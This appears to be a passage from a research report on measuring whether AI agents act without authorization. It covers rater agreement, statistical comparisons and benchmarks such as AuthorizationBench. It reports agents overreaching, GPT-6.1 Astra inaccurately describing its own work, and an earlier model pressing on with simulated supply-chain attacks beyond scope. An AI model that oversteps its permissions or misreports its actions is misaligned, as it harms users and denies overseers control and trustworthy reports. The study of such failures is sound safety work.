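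Raters usually agree about what an assistant did, but less often about whether it was allowed to do it. In Pochampally's study, two reviewers agreed on 97.0% of 200 tool calls when judging whether each carried out the intended action. Most calls matched, so the reviewers would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.687. Three students also labeled 156 scenarios by whether an agent should act or do something else, such as ask first. Their agreement was only 0.543 on a similar scale.

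In one AuthorizationBench case, a user asked an AI agent to send the dates of some performances to a booking agent, and the AI also sent the venue, city and ticket tier. The automated judge classified the extra details as harmless context, but the human judge thought the user had authorized only the dates.

Zhang and colleagues reduce such disputes by listing each task's forbidden actions beforehand, though they acknowledge that this misses any overreach nobody thought to list. A tester could start from such a list and have the raters check every other consequential action. The raters should settle disputes only after the tester has recorded their original labels, so that readers can see how often they disagreed.

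### A worked comparison

Suppose a tester runs 200 different tasks once under each condition. Without messages, the assistant takes an unwanted action in 8 runs, or 4%. With notices only, it does so in 26 runs, or 13%. The difference is 9 percentage points, with a standard error of √(0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 200 + 0.13 × 0.87 ÷ 200), or about 2.75 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the difference, from about 3.6 to 14.4 points.

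The increase is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. It suggests that this assistant takes more unwanted actions on tasks like these when it can send notices. It does not show that the assistant announced those actions, that it would have ignored a refusal, or that real users would lose files at this rate.

Suppose an assistant took 150 consequential actions, and raters find that 26 were unwanted, one in each run, and that the assistant announced 21 of those. The announced-but-unauthorized share is then 21 ÷ 150, or 14%. If the assistant had taken another 150 authorized actions, the share would have been 7%, even though the user would have suffered the same 21 losses. Timing also matters, because hardly any user could have objected if the median announcement came four seconds before the action.

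The comparison model might go from 8 unwanted actions without messages to 13 with notices, a rise of 2.5 percentage points. The surprise score would then account for the remaining 6.5 points, but the 95% interval for that figure runs from about −0.4 to 13.4, which includes zero. So 200 runs per condition can be enough to detect the behavior but too few to show that the surprise score causes it. With 800 runs per condition, the interval would narrow to about 3.0 to 10.0 if the rates stayed the same.

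The interval also assumes that the runs are independent. If the tester had run 50 tasks four times each, one unusually tempting task could account for several of the unwanted actions. Zhang and colleagues encountered this problem when they compared overreach with and without direct harm. They got p = 0.002 when they treated all 2,184 matched runs as independent, but p = 0.12 when they treated each of the 91 pairs of scenarios as one observation. Repeated runs are still useful for finding rare failures, provided that the tester averages the results for each task before comparing conditions.

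### What existing benchmarks measure

*Measuring the Permission Gate* uses a benchmark called AmPermBench to test the automated check in Claude Code. Its 128 prompts make the user's aim clear but leave the target, the extent of the change or the risk vague. The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and the check missed 81.0% of those that went too far (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%). One reason is that 36.8% of the actions were edits to files inside the project, which the check doesn't review. Among the 160 actions it reviewed, it missed 70.3% of those that went too far and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

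These figures come from prompts written to be difficult, so they don't contradict Anthropic's 17%. AmPermBench also tests the check rather than the agent, so it wouldn't show whether an agent had warned its user before an edit, or had asked and then gone ahead without an answer.

Some of the same researchers tested the agents themselves in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They wrote 69 software-maintenance tasks, such as deleting old branches, with 32 wordings of each, for 2,208 prompts in total. They switched off confirmation for individual actions and compared the simulated system before and after each run. Across five combinations of agent and model, the agent affected the wrong thing or went too far in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which it acted. Hints that a mistake would be widespread or permanent barely made the agents more reluctant to act.

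If an agent does nothing, Ji and colleagues record whether it asked for clarification, refused or put the task off. If it acts, they score only the effects, so a deletion gets the same result whether or not the agent announced it.

AuthorizationBench comes closest to the four-condition test. Zhang and colleagues ran its 286 tasks, based on 44 real cases of overreach, with each combination of four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three software frameworks. Agents overreached in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, and the rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across combinations. When an agent made contact, a simulated user replied and refused any forbidden action the agent mentioned, much as in the fourth condition.

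Agents that contacted the user before finishing overreached in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that did not. Cautious agents may both contact the user more and overreach less, so this does not show that contact prevents overreach.

The agent contacted the user in 313 of the 1,315 runs with overreach, but in 214 of those it did so only after the first forbidden action. It therefore wrote to the user before overreaching in at most 99 runs, or about 8% of the 1,315. Some of those messages were probably about something else. If the rest mentioned the forbidden action, the user had presumably refused it. So these agents mostly overreached without warning, as one would expect if nobody had trained them on a surprise score.

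However, AuthorizationBench treats announcements and requests alike. It counts every use of a tool called "ask_user" as consulting the user, and the simulated user refuses "I'll do this" just as it refuses "May I do this?"

Pochampally instead distinguishes asking for permission from asking for a missing fact. Ten models judged proposed actions in short scenarios, and later carried out 48 of the same scenarios as tasks with simulated tools. Every model asked less often when it had to act. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate of asking, for example, fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. A tester should therefore watch what an assistant does and give little weight to what it says it would do.

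When a run ended in a question, Pochampally replied with a fixed approval. In 117 of the 120 cases where a model had simply asked for permission, it then went ahead. Pochampally never refused or stayed silent, so the study can't show whether the models would have gone ahead without approval.

Another of Pochampally's results is a reason to compare conditions rather than rely on one score. A crude keyword rule, written after seeing the benchmark, agreed with the students' labels more often than eight of the ten models did. But its decision changed in only 9 of 48 pairs of scenarios that differed in one important detail, such as whether the user could undo the action. An assistant could have a low overall rate of overreach and still ignore every refusal.

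None of these benchmarks distinguishes announcing from asking. Adding that distinction to AuthorizationBench would take fairly little work, because it already has a reachable user and records when each message arrived. It would also need a user who stays silent, a one-way channel, and a label for whether each message asked for a decision.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

Developers have begun to treat overreach as a reason to withhold a model. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the *Wall Street Journal* reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model sometimes continued tasks without asking the user for permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and inaccurately described what it had done.

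In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Jain said it also did not quite meet the bar in how it told users about its work.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks, and that Jain finds it hard to balance this persistence with staying in scope. A developer who rewards persistence may well teach a model to treat the need for permission as another obstacle to overcome.

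These press accounts give no failure rates and don't say whether the model announced its unauthorized actions beforehand, so the decision is not evidence that models exploit a surprise score. But testers do have another reason to work from software records, because a model that misreports what it has done, as this one did, could also misreport what the user allowed.

### How the test can mislead

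An assistant that recognizes it is in a test may be more careful because someone is watching, or less careful because the photographs aren't real. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* describes a possible case of less careful behavior. The UK's AI Security Institute found that an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, completed simulated supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs. It sometimes continued after the instructions said that anything not listed was out of bounds. The institute noted that the model's awareness of the simulation could have influenced this.

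If the assistant suspects a test equally under all four conditions, the differences between them are still informative. But a user who never answers may seem especially artificial, so the tester should make the silence plausible, for instance with a calendar that shows the user on a flight. If the assistant mentions a test in its recorded reasoning, the tester can report those runs separately.

A simulated user who always refuses is also too simple. In Yan's study, participants who decided on each action individually allowed the agent to phone the airport in 88.2% of cases, but to post publicly about the trip in only 20.6%. Real users also change their minds, answer only part of a question, or give in to a persuasive message. An assistant that stops at a scripted "no" may not stop at "hmm, I'd rather not". The tester can vary the wording of refusals and add runs in which the user agrees,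 to see whether the assistant asks at all when the answer might be yes.

The wording of the notice tool's description could produce the effect the test is supposed to measure. If the description reads "Tell the user before you make important changes", the assistant may reasonably conclude that telling is enough. A neutral description would say only that the tool shows a message and that the user can't reply. Pochampally found that rewording a question without changing its meaning changed how often one model chose to act by up to 52.5 percentage points, so the tester should try several descriptions and report the spread of results.

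Finally, the test may penalize honest notices about harmless actions. For example, a rater who overlooks the user's standing permission for nightly updates would mark a restart warning as a fault. A rater who reads an instruction too narrowly would make the same error. In 12 of Pochampally's scenarios, the agent proposed something the user had not asked for, and in 8 of those, most of the students still thought it should go ahead. If a developer trained the assistant to avoid these mistakenly marked faults, it might learn to stop telling users what it is doing.

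The tester can measure how often raters penalize notices themselves instead of a lack of permission by including tasks in which the user has clearly authorized the action and the assistant should send a notice. Raters who mark the assistant down for sending it are making this error, because the assistant already had permission.
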